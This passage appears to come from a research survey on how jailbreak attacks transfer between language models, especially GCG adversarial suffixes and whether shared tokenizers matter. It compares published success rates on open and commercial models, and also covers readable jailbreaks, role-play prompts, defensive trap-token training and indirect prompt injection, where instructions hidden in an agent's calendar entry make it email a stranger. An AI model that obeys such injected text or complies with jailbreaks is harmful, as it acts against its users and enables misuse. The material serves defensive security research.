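| Mistral | 11 / 13 | 1 / 1 | 94 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 63 |
| Llama 2 | 20 / 25 | 4 / 5 | 44 / 59 | 40 / 41 | 24 / 73 |
| Vicuna | 10 / 12 | 1 / 1 | 34 / 44 | 0 / 0 | 91 / 97 |

Llama 2, which shares a tokenizer with Vicuna, is the best outside source for Vicuna if success in either position counts, at 73% against 52% to 63% for the others. This is what one would expect if a shared tokenizer helped, but the lead disappears when the string stays in the suffix position, where the search optimized it. Llama 2's suffixes then transfer to Vicuna at a rate of 24%, and DeepSeek's at 25%. No other model's suffixes, including Vicuna's, ever worked on Llama 2. The highest transfer rate for the suffix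 position is 44%, from Llama 2 to Mistral, which have different tokenizers.

Eddoubi and colleagues also optimized strings to go before the request. In that position, strings optimized on Llama 2, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen2.5 worked on Vicuna for 54%, 53%, 52% and 48% of requests, respectively. These rates are suspiciously similar, given that the four searches used different tokenizers. Almost any garbled string before a request may weaken Vicuna's refusals, or Vicuna may answer many of these requests anyway. The tables include neither a rate without an attack nor a test with random strings, so we cannot tell transfer from a general weakness of the target. DeepSeek's suffixes raise the same doubt because they worked more than twice as often on Vicuna as on DeepSeek itself.

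Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide another comparison on Vicuna in *Guiding not Forcing*. They suspected that GCG's strings transfer so poorly because its loss rewards one exact opening phrase. Jailbroken models often word or format their answers differently, and the usual format varies between models. Optimizing a string to produce the exact phrase may therefore mean overcoming the source model's usual wording and format, which does not help on another model. Yang and colleagues relaxed the wording requirement and added readable instructions to the prompt.

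With Llama 3 8B as the source, this raised the average success rate on seven targets from 18.4% to 50.3%. Two of the targets are commercial models. For the other five, which are open models that don't share Llama 3's tokenizer, the average rose from 15.2% to 53.2%. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B as the source, which shares its tokenizer with Vicuna but not with the other targets. All rates are averages over three runs on 200 requests.

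| Target | From Llama 3, standard search | From Llama 3, looser search | From Llama 2, standard search | From Llama 2, looser search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2 | 21.0 | source model | source model |
| Llama 3 8B | source model | source model | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5 | 87.5 | 25.3 | 81.8 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0 | 58.8 | 32.3 | 67.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8 | 88.2 | 18.7 | 82.3 |

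Vicuna shares a tokenizer with Llama 2 but not with Llama 3. Switching the source model from Llama 3 to Llama 2 changes the transfer rate to Vicuna from 17.8% to 18.7% with the standard search and from 88.2% to 82.3% with the looser one. Using the looser search instead of the standard one has a much larger effect, raising the rate by 64 to 70 points.

Most of the gain depends on the readable instructions, which are ordinary text and survive a change of tokenizer, so it does not show that gibberish strings now transfer better. With the readable instructions but the original strict scoring, the average from Llama 3 was 44.8%. With the looser scoring but no readable instructions, it was 14.1%, which is below the standard search. The main comparison does not test the readable instructions without an optimized string, so it is unclear how much the string still contributes. Part of the gain also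 reflects a stronger attack in general, since success on Llama 3 itself rose from 31.5% to 85.2%.

Even so, the looser search reached at most 21% on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, but exceeded 80% on Qwen2 and Vicuna. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the targets' safety training. Other explanations are possible, and *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer.

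### Fine-tuned descendants and defended versions

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights but not its tokenizer, so it shows how much transfer can fall when the tokens stay the same. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight released chat models on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. (They call the released models "pretrained", but all eight had gone through safety training.) Without an attack, the original models and their fine-tuned versions gave almost no harmful answers, so requests that the targets would have answered anyway do not inflate the transfer rates.

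Tan and colleagues ran GCG on each original model and counted a request as a success only if the attack worked on both the original and the descendant. Averaged over five descendants, the success rate ranged from 9.4% for Llama 2 13B to 39.6% for Baichuan2 7B. When they ran GCG directly on the descendants, it succeeded for 29.6% to 70.2% of requests.

| Original model | GCG on the original, tried on descendants | GCG directly on descendants | Ratio |
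|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 0.39 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 48.4% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 0.38 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6% | 70.2% | 0.56 |

The transferred attack succeeded between a third and a little over half as often as a direct attack, even though each descendant was trained on its new data only once and kept the same tokenizer. Some of the gap comes from the counting rule, which excludes requests where the attack failed on the original model but worked on the descendant. The rest comes from changes in the weights.

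Tan and colleagues also tested suffixes from a joint search on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. These worked for 40.2% of requests on descendants of Llama 2 7B, but for only 0.6% on descendants of Llama 2 13B, which has the same tokenizer. The rates for descendants of models with other tokenizers were in between, at 21.8% for Baichuan2, 19.0% for DeepSeek, 9.8% for Gemma, 9.0% for Qwen, 2.8% for Qwen2.5 and 1.4% for Llama 3.

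This is better evidence on Llama 2 than Meade and colleagues' result because the suffixes did work on close relatives of a source model. GCG also worked on the descendants of the 13B model when applied to them directly, succeeding for 29.6% of requests. But a suffix for the smaller Llama 2 model did not work on the larger one, even though both received the same tokens.

The paper's attack method uses the original model's internal activations to guide the search and transfers much better. It reached 62.6% to 89.0% on that model's descendants, and often more than 60% on the descendants of unrelated models, most of which have a different tokenizer. The original model was usually the best source for attacks on its own descendants, but attacks from Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's. The prompts passed a filter that blocks unnatural text, so they probably resemble ordinary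 language more than GCG's suffixes do.

Tan and colleagues also predicted which attacks would survive fine-tuning. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama 2 7B, using attacks whose outcomes they knew on four of its fine-tuned descendants. The classifier was about 75% accurate at predicting whether an attack would transfer to the fifth. All the models used the same tokenizer, so the classifier must have picked up other differences between the attacks.

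Other training can remove transfer altogether without changing the tokenizer. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026; since renamed *Snare*) adapted Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B to resist automated searches. It trained each model so that a chosen set of rare "trap" tokens look promising to a search but rarely lead to a harmful answer. If a search succeeds anyway, the trap tokens in the suffix are meant to reveal the attack. The training changed only a small add-on to the weights.

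Du and colleagues tested transfer with the looser search from *Guiding not Forcing*. Suffixes optimized on an original model worked well on that model, but their success rate fell to zero on its adapted version. The adapted versions had been trained specifically as a defence, so the result does not apply to fine-tuning in general. In Tan and colleagues' study, models descended from an original through ordinary fine-tuning remained partly vulnerable.

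The zero also depends on an unusual definition of success. Du and colleagues count a harmful answer as a failed attack if the suffix contains trap tokens. The looser search, run directly on the adapted models, produced 91 harmful answers, but every suffix contained trap tokens, so the reported success rate was zero. There was no particular reason for suffixes from the original models to contain these tokens, so the definition probably explains little of the drop in transfer. But the paper does not separately report how many harmful answers the transferred suffixes produced.

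### Comparing pairs with and without a shared tokenizer

A fair comparison takes one target at a time and compares a source that shares its tokenizer with sources that do not. Averaging all same-tokenizer pairs and all different-tokenizer pairs would be misleading because the targets vary so much. Nearly all attacks fail on Llama 2, while suffixes from almost any source work on Vicuna. Three of the studies allow a comparison by target. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 share a tokenizer, so Du and colleagues' tests on undefended models add a pair outside the Llama family. The rates from *Beyond Suffixes* are for the suffix position only.

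| Target | Study | Source with the same tokenizer | Sources with other tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Eddoubi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B: 24% | DeepSeek: 25%, Mistral: 19%, Qwen2.5: 15% |
| Vicuna 7B | Yang and colleagues, standard search | Llama 2 7B: 18.7% | Llama 3 8B: 17.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Yang and colleagues, looser search | Llama 2 7B: 82.3% | Llama 3 8B: 88.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Eddoubi and colleagues | Vicuna 7B: 0% | DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen2.5: 0% |
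| Llama 2 7B | Du and colleagues, looser search | Vicuna 13B: 10% | Llama 3 8B: 10%, Qwen2.5 7B: 6% |
| Qwen2 14B | Du and colleagues, looser search | Qwen2.5 7B: 3% | Llama 3 8B: 16%, Vicuna 13B: 2% |

Transfer rates can be safely compared only within a row. Yang and colleagues measured 21% for the looser search from Llama 3 to Llama 2, but Du and colleagues measured 10% for the same pair with different requests and a different judge.

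No source with the target's tokenizer beats the best other source in its row by more than one percentage point. These sources also have the advantage of sharing much of their training with the target, since Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2 and the two Qwen models come from one developer. Because the two advantages together did not produce better transfer, the shared tokenizer alone is unlikely to help much in these pairs, unless something else cancelled out its benefit.

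The search also works better on some source models than on others, which could hide a benefit. In Eddoubi and colleagues' experiment, GCG succeeded for 40% of requests on Llama 2 and 94% on Mistral, so Llama 2 yielded fewer working suffixes to transfer. With only 100 requests, two rates near 25% can also differ by about 12 points by chance, so a modest tokenizer effect would not show up.

"Different tokenizer" is also a crude category. The Qwen and Llama 3 vocabularies both build on that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they have many tokens in common. None of these studies reports how many of a suffix's tokens stayed the same on the target. If the share is usually above 80%, as Nurlanov and colleagues found for their suffixes, most of these pairs involve a fairly small change in tokens, and their results are weak evidence about a target whose tokenizer would break up nearly the whole suffix.

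Results for individual pairs show that a shared tokenizer is not enough for transfer. Suffixes from Vicuna 7B never worked on Llama 2 7B, and those from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B almost never worked on the descendants of Llama 2 13B. A shared tokenizer is also not necessary, at least for attacks that include some readable text, since attacks from the looser search on Llama 3 worked on Vicuna for 88% of requests. For pure GCG suffixes, the best example is the 44% transfer rate from Llama 2 to Mistral, but without a baseline for Mistral, it is unclear how much of that is due to the suffixes. To separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of shared ancestry, researchers would need versions of one model that differ only in how they split text.

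## Transfer rates to commercial models, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, suffixes found on small open models made GPT-3.5 answer most of the harmful requests in a large test. In 2026, strings from a similar search almost never worked on GPT-5. In both cases, the source and target models had different tokenizers. The lower success rate could mean that a different tokenizer now gives better protection, or that commercial models have changed in other ways.

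### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues used GCG to make three suffixes. Two came from separate runs on Vicuna 7B and 13B, and the third came from a run that also included Guanaco 7B and 13B. They tested the suffixes on 388 harmful requests that the search had not used. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each commercial model complied with.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
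|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus an instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

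The last row contains the ensemble rates, the paper's best-known results. For Claude 2, four attempts per request succeeded on only about eight of the 388 requests. The paper's text gives higher rates for the two GPT models (87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4) and does not explain the difference.

Success is counted more generously in the PaLM-2 column than in the others. Zou and colleagues took one answer per input from the GPT and Claude models, with random sampling switched off. From PaLM-2 they took eight randomly sampled answers and counted a success if any of them complied. If every request were equally easy to break, a suffix that succeeded in 5.4% of single answers would reach 36.1% under this rule. The suffixes still had an effect, since requests without them never succeeded on PaLM-2 even with eight answers.

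The table shows that transfer rates can differ widely even when the tokenizers are the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a vocabulary, so both received the long joined suffix as the same tokens, but it worked for 79.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 24.2% on GPT-4. On Claude 1, the better Vicuna suffix worked for 2.6% of requests and the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco for 37.6%, although all the source models use the LLaMA tokenizer and so had the same mismatch with Claude's. This does not establish that adding Guanaco caused the improvement, because the higher rate comes from a single suffix from the four-model run, and another run might have turned out differently.

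Zou and colleagues warn that 500 steps can be too many, because transfer from the four-model run declined in the second half of the search. They still chose the suffixes for the table by their loss on the source models after 500 steps. An attacker who stopped earlier might have had more success against the commercial models.

They suspected that GPT-3.5 was especially vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

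### Later tests of the same kind of suffix

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, repeated the experiment on newer targets with five GCG suffixes. Two were Zou and colleagues' published suffixes, one came from a new search on Vicuna 7B, and two from searches on Llama 2 7B. They tried each suffix three times on each of 100 harmful requests and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of the 15 answers was harmful. As a baseline, they also sent each request 15 times without a suffix.

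| Target | Request alone | With GCG suffixes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 100% | 17 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7% | 42% | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 40% | 18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% | −3 |

Vicuna and Llama 2 were also source models, so the first two rows do not measure pure transfer. The suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 by 43 points, from 56% to 99%, the largest gain in the table. On GPT-4o, the gain was 8 points. On Claude Sonnet 4, the suffixes succeeded three fewer times in 100 than plain requests, which may be due to chance.

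*SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a new GCG suffix, optimized on Vicuna 7B, on Zou and colleagues' 388 requests. It worked for 3.1% of requests on GPT-3.5, 1.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and none on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT-3.5 rate is less than a tenth of the 34.3% that Zou and colleagues measured for their own Vicuna suffix. But that suffix was the better of two, and it was optimized on two Vicuna models instead of one. The studies also used different judges, and OpenAI had released newer versions of GPT-3.5 in the meantime.

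Jeong and colleagues' other results suggest that the search method explains much of the gap. They tested four variants of GCG, each in its usual form and in a form that spreads the optimized tokens through the request. All eight attacks used Vicuna 7B as the source and succeeded there on 61% to 81% of requests. On GPT-3.5, they succeeded on 3.1% to 50.8%. Every attack involved the same pair of source and target tokenizers, so the difference must come from the strings themselves. On GPT-4o, however, none exceeded 1.8%, and the best result on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 6.7%.

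Other recent methods show the same divide between GPT-3.5 and its successors. A suffix that *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimized on Vicuna 7B worked for 82% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rates stayed low on GPT-4 Turbo and on the Flash versions of Gemini 1.5 and 2. *SALSA* (2026) describes a model trained to write suffixes from examples that worked on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Its suffixes reached 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 is therefore vulnerable to suffixes from models with several tokenizers that differ from its own.

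### Strings hidden in an agent's documents

The most detailed transfer results for newer commercial models come from prompt injection, a different kind of attack. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as a calendar entry, hoping the agent will obey it. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email or transfer money.

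*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who is invited to an event, and the event's calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger. GCG can add optimized tokens around such an instruction to make the agent more likely to follow it.

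Hofer and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried the resulting strings on seven larger models. They optimized each "single-task" string for one combination of user task and hidden instruction, and each "universal" string for 18 combinations at once.

| Target | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
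| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

These rates are not directly comparable with those for chat models. A chat jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In AgentDojo, the hidden task may be as ordinary as sending an email, and the agent fails by treating text in a document as an order from its user. Success also requires the agent to call the right tool with the right details, not just write a few harmful sentences. Software then checks whether, for example, the email was sent.

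The attack also differs from a pure suffix in that it places 15 optimized tokens before the hidden instruction and 15 after it. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, putting all 30 tokens after the instruction lowered the success rate from about 14% to about 3%, so a pure suffix would probably transfer less well than the table suggests.

Hofer and colleagues also tested transfer on only 20 task combinations, chosen because the attack had worked on them against Qwen3-4B. On the full set of 80, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B in 23% to 24% of runs. Each of the 20 combinations accounts for five percentage points of the transfer rate, so two vulnerable ones would be enough to produce the 7.7% on Gemini.

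The Qwen models share a tokenizer and much of their training, so either could explain the split between them and the rest. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training are the main barrier to transfer, but their experiment does not separate these from differences in tokenizer. It also used only one source model, and an attack found by a joint search on several might transfer better.

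Hofer and colleagues also tested readable injections, in which one language model writes an injection in ordinary language and revises it based on the target's response. They ran this method directly against GPT-5, so it did not depend on transfer from another model. It succeeded in only 4.5% to 4.7% of runs, compared with about 45% on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 largely ignored fake system alerts that worked well on Qwen3-4B, and it often asked the user for more details before acting. Since even attacks written specifically for GPT-5 succeeded less than 5% of the time, a rate below 2% for strings from another model is weak evidence that the tokenizer stopped them.

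Gemini's higher rate also has a plausible explanation that does not involve tokens, which is that Gemini 2.5 Flash may simply be easier to inject than the GPT-5 models. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small model to write suffixes for AgentDojo, using up to 260 trials on the target for each task combination. These suffixes succeeded 58.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% on GPT-5-nano. The best handwritten injections, which involve no search, succeeded 23.6% and 1.6% of the time on the same two models.

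### Newer attacks on newer models

Newer commercial models are not always more resistant to transferred attacks than older ones. *JailBound* (2026) reports transfer from Qwen2.5 14B to nine commercial models. Averaged over the attack's two variants, the success rate was higher on GPT-5.1 (32.9%) than on GPT-4.1 (29.5%), and higher on Gemini 3 Pro (47.5%) than on Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.2%). It was 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

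The variant designed for the strongest possible attack on the source model transferred less well to every target. It reached 38.2% on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 56.8% for the other variant. *JailBound* suggests that this variant overfits to the source model, which would match the decline that Zou and colleagues saw in the second half of their search.

*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports still higher rates. Jailbreaks optimized on an open model succeeded 70% to 77% of the time on GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 52.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5. These are small, inexpensive models, so the figures may not apply to the same companies' strongest ones. Nurlanov and colleagues also report transfer to GPT and Gemini models using a gradient-free search.

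*JailBound* and the diffusion study show that an attacker can optimize a jailbreak on an open model and use it on a recent commercial one with a different tokenizer. Both use newer methods than GCG, so their results are not evidence that GCG's gibberish suffixes still transfer.

### Why a commercial test cannot isolate the tokenizer

The published success rate of an attack on a commercial model depends partly on the company's filters. One filter may block the input before the model reads it, and another may block the answer. Suppose a model would comply with 40% of attacks, but one filter stops half of the inputs and another stops half of the harmful answers. The measured rate is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, the same as for an unfiltered model that complies with 10% of attacks. An outside tester can't distinguish the two cases unless the service returns a recognizable error message.

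Such filters already affected the 2023 results. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website often blocked a request before the model responded, while the API had no such filter. In one case, they got Claude 2 to comply by first playing a word game that replaced key terms in the request. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the suffixes succeeded 12.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers reached the model through a reseller that added Amazon's safety filter. They think the filter probably lowered the rate.

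Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, had the same problem on Microsoft's Azure service. Transferred GCG attacks succeeded for 31.3% of requests on GPT-4.1 and for none on GPT-5. They write that GPT-5 often began a harmful answer, which a separate filter then blocked. However, the error message they reproduce lists the prompt as the cause of the block. If the filter stopped the prompt itself, GPT-5 might never have read it, and the result would not show how its tokenizer handled the attack.

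Companies can also respond to published attacks by blocking the exact strings, training the next model on similar ones, or both. Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected their examples to stop working. Luo and Han's results do not show whether OpenAI took either step for GPT-3.5. Their suffixes worked well on a 2024 version of the model, but three of the five were new, and the published success rate combines all five.

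Each new model also differs from its predecessor in many ways at once, which may include its pretraining text, size, safety training and tokenizer. Many newer models also reason before they answer. Luo and Han switched reasoning off where they could, while Hofer and colleagues tested GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning. In the Qwen results, the universal strings succeeded 29.6% of the time on the standard 235B model and 22.3% on its reasoning version, which suggests reasoning lowers the rate somewhat.

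Finally, outsiders may not know how the target splits the suffix. Anthropic lets customers count tokens but does not publish the vocabulary of its current models, so researchers can't calculate token consistency for them. A clean test would need two versions of one commercial model that differ only in their tokenizer, which no company offers.

### Does the fall since 2023 show that tokenizers protect?

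Transfer rates were highest in 2023, when source and target models already used different tokenizers. Suffixes from Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5, even though the two models split text differently. A different tokenizer alone therefore cannot explain why suffixes fail on later models. The tokenizer could be the cause only if newer vocabularies broke up the suffixes much more than GPT-3.5's did.

Readable attacks are a better test of whether tokenizers caused the fall. If they did, gibberish should have stopped working while old jailbreaks in plain English continued to work, since a model can read ordinary words however its tokenizer splits them. Luo and Han tested three well-known role-play prompts that ask the model to act as a character without rules. All three worked on Vicuna for at least 95% of requests. None worked on GPT-4o, and the best reached 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests worked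 more often, at 7% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han attribute the failure of the role-play prompts to safety training against such characters.

Lian and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 show a similar drop across many kinds of attack. PAIR and TAP use a language model to write readable jailbreaks. The last row of the table shows their own method, which builds short, readable suffixes using an open model such as Vicuna.

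| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 16.3% | 0% |
| Transferred GCG | 31.3% | 0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 4.3% | 0% |
| PAIR | 41.0% | 0% |
| TAP | 43.3% | 0% |
| Lian and colleagues' method | 46.7% | 18.7% |

GPT-5 resisted PAIR and TAP as completely as it resisted GCG. It also refused the plain requests that GPT-4.1 had sometimes answered. Stricter safety training or filtering would explain all of these changes, while a new tokenizer would explain at most the increased resistance to GCG.

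The last row also shows that transfer depends heavily on the text of the suffix. On GPT-5, 1.7% of attacks worked when the search extended the suffix by one token at a time, compared with 18.7% when it added four at a time, which Lian and colleagues say preserves more of the meaning.

Hofer and colleagues also cite a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues described in 2026. Of the attacks that worked on a Qwen model, 95 failed on every closed commercial model tested. If most of these attacks were in readable language, as is usual in such competitions, the change of tokenizer is unlikely to explain why they failed.

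Gibberish suffixes have lost more of their effect than the best readable attacks, which is consistent with tokenizers playing a role. Two readable attacks in Luo and Han's study disguise the request as part of a larger task or as computer code. On GPT-4o, they worked for 98% and 97% of requests, while the GCG suffixes, which are gibberish, worked for 15%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 60% and 24%, compared with 2% for GCG. The readable attacks had 36 attempts per request and GCG had 15, but that difference is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

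This gap could come from the different tokenizer, overfitting to the source model's weights, or safety training that covered gibberish more thoroughly than disguised requests. Separating these explanations requires at least knowing what share of each suffix's tokens stays the same under each target's tokenizer, and none of these studies of commercial models reports it.

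## Jailbreaks written in ordinary language

Many jailbreaks are made of ordinary sentences. An attacker may ask the model to play a character, present the request as fiction, research or a programming task, or try to persuade the model, for instance by appealing to authority. Either a person or another language model can write these prompts. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt and revises it in response to the target's replies until the target complies. TAP does the same but follows several lines of revision at once.

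A change of tokenizer should matter less for jailbreaks written in ordinary language than for GCG suffixes. A model can read ordinary words however its tokenizer splits them, and a persuasive sentence works through its meaning.

A readable jailbreak can still be specific to one model. PAIR keeps whatever wording works on the source model, and another model may respond differently to the same words.

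### Overfitting without a change of tokenizer

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, examined how GCG and PAIR attacks change when they move from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B, which has the same tokenizer. To find which tokens a model relies on when it judges a prompt, they appended an unfinished sentence about the prompt's intent, removed each token in turn, and measured how much the model's next-word prediction changed. They call a token's share of the total change its perceived importance.

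In the main example, the two words that reveal the harm in a short request had 58% of the importance on the source model. After GCG added its suffix, the suffix had 63% and the two words had 15%. On Llama 2 13B, the same suffix had 35%, and the two words' share rose to 26%. The share of PAIR's text, which surrounds the request, fell from 67% on the source model to 43% on the target model. Swapping the two halves of the suffix also reduced its share on the source model, from 63% to 40%, and swapping PAIR's opening and closing text reduced their share from 67% to 49%.

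Lin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of attack overfit to the source model's parameters and to one exact order of tokens. The percentages come from a single request, but the researchers also summed the changes in importance between source and target over a standard set of 520 requests. The total was 12,936 for GCG and 9,265 for PAIR, in units that have no meaning by themselves. Every token adds to the sum, and PAIR's text in the example is about seven times as long as GCG's suffix, so PAIR's smaller total suggests that each of its tokens depends much less on the source model.

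Attacks from Llama 2 7B were tested on six target models. The success rate is the share of answers that contain no refusal phrase. For the harm score, GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Target | Same tokenizer as source? | GCG success | PAIR success | GCG harm score | PAIR harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | yes | 1.4% | 56.2% | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Vicuna 13B | yes | 92.3% | 79.6% | 3.23 | 1.89 |
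| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 1.7% | 67.3% | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| Mistral 7B | no | 96.1% | 81.8% | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 | no | 27.2% | 85.6% | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| o1-preview | no | 43.3% | 72.1% | 1.53 | 1.77 |

GCG almost always failed on one of the two targets that share the source's tokenizer and almost always succeeded on the other. Its results were split the same way on the two open targets with different tokenizers. PAIR's success rates vary much less, but its harm scores are low, even on Vicuna and Mistral, where answers to GCG's prompts scored above 3. Many answers to PAIR's prompts evidently contained neither a refusal phrase nor much harmful content, so counting refusal phrases overstates PAIR's effectiveness.

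The paper's own attack replaces harmless words in the request with similar ones chosen using BERT, an older model whose WordPiece tokenizer differs from Llama 2's in both vocabulary and algorithm. With a single query per request, the attack got past Llama 2 13B's refusals 72.7% of the time, with an average harm score of 3.05. However, the prompts printed in the paper also supply the start of the model's answer, so the replaced words may not account for all of the success.

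### Optimized and model-written attacks on the same targets

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested many attacks on the same set of 2023 models and trained a judge that agreed with human labels 93% of the time. When they ran PAIR directly on Llama 2 13B, it succeeded for only 15% of ordinary harmful requests, whereas Lin and colleagues counted 56% for PAIR prompts transferred from a smaller model. The two studies used different requests and versions of PAIR, but *HarmBench*'s stricter judge probably explains much of the gap.

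HarmBench includes two attacks designed for transfer. One uses GCG suffixes from a joint search on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The other uses TAP prompts, which the open model Mixtral wrote with GPT-4 as both target and judge. The table compares their success rates, in percent on 200 requests, with those of plain requests, model-written persuasion and handwritten templates that circulated online.

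| Target | Plain request | GCG | TAP | Persuasion | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 48.4 | 75.9 | 10.3 | 28.4 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 12.5 | 58.6 | 82.4 | 19.2 | 36.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 15.2 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 16.5 | 45.6 | 79.9 | 10.8 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 35.0 | 55.8 | 60.3 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 66.8 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
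| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 15.6 | 32.7 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The GPT-4 row does not measure transfer for TAP, since the search ran on GPT-4. GPT-3.5 shares GPT-4's tokenizer, but the prompts worked at least as well on Baichuan 2 13B, which does not. They mostly failed on Llama 2 and never worked on Claude. (Claude and Gemini also had filters that outsiders could not switch off.)

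Readability alone does not make an attack transfer. The persuasion prompts often did no better than plain requests, although Mazeika and colleagues had to replace the model trained to write them with a general one, which may have weakened the attack. The handwritten templates lost nearly all their effect on GPT-3.5 between its June and November 2023 versions, while plain requests became more successful. Both versions used the same tokenizer, so it cannot have caused the drop. OpenAI may have trained the later version to refuse these well-known templates.

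HarmBench's results can also be used to estimate how much an attack loses when it is transferred to another model. Five open targets have different tokenizers from the source models: Qwen 7B and 14B, Baichuan 2 7B and 13B, and Mistral 7B. A GCG search for a shared suffix succeeded for 73.9% of requests on average when run directly on each target, while the transferred suffixes succeeded for 60.3%. TAP succeeded for 68.1% when run directly and 76.8% when transferred from GPT-4. TAP probably did better after transfer because GPT-4 was a better judge during the search than Mixtral, which judged the direct runs, and this benefit outweighed any loss from the transfer.

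### Successful human attacks tried on other models

Public competitions provide larger collections of readable attacks. Most of these attacks are prompt injections against agents, so their success rates cannot be compared with those for chat jailbreaks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. The organizers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on less robust models.

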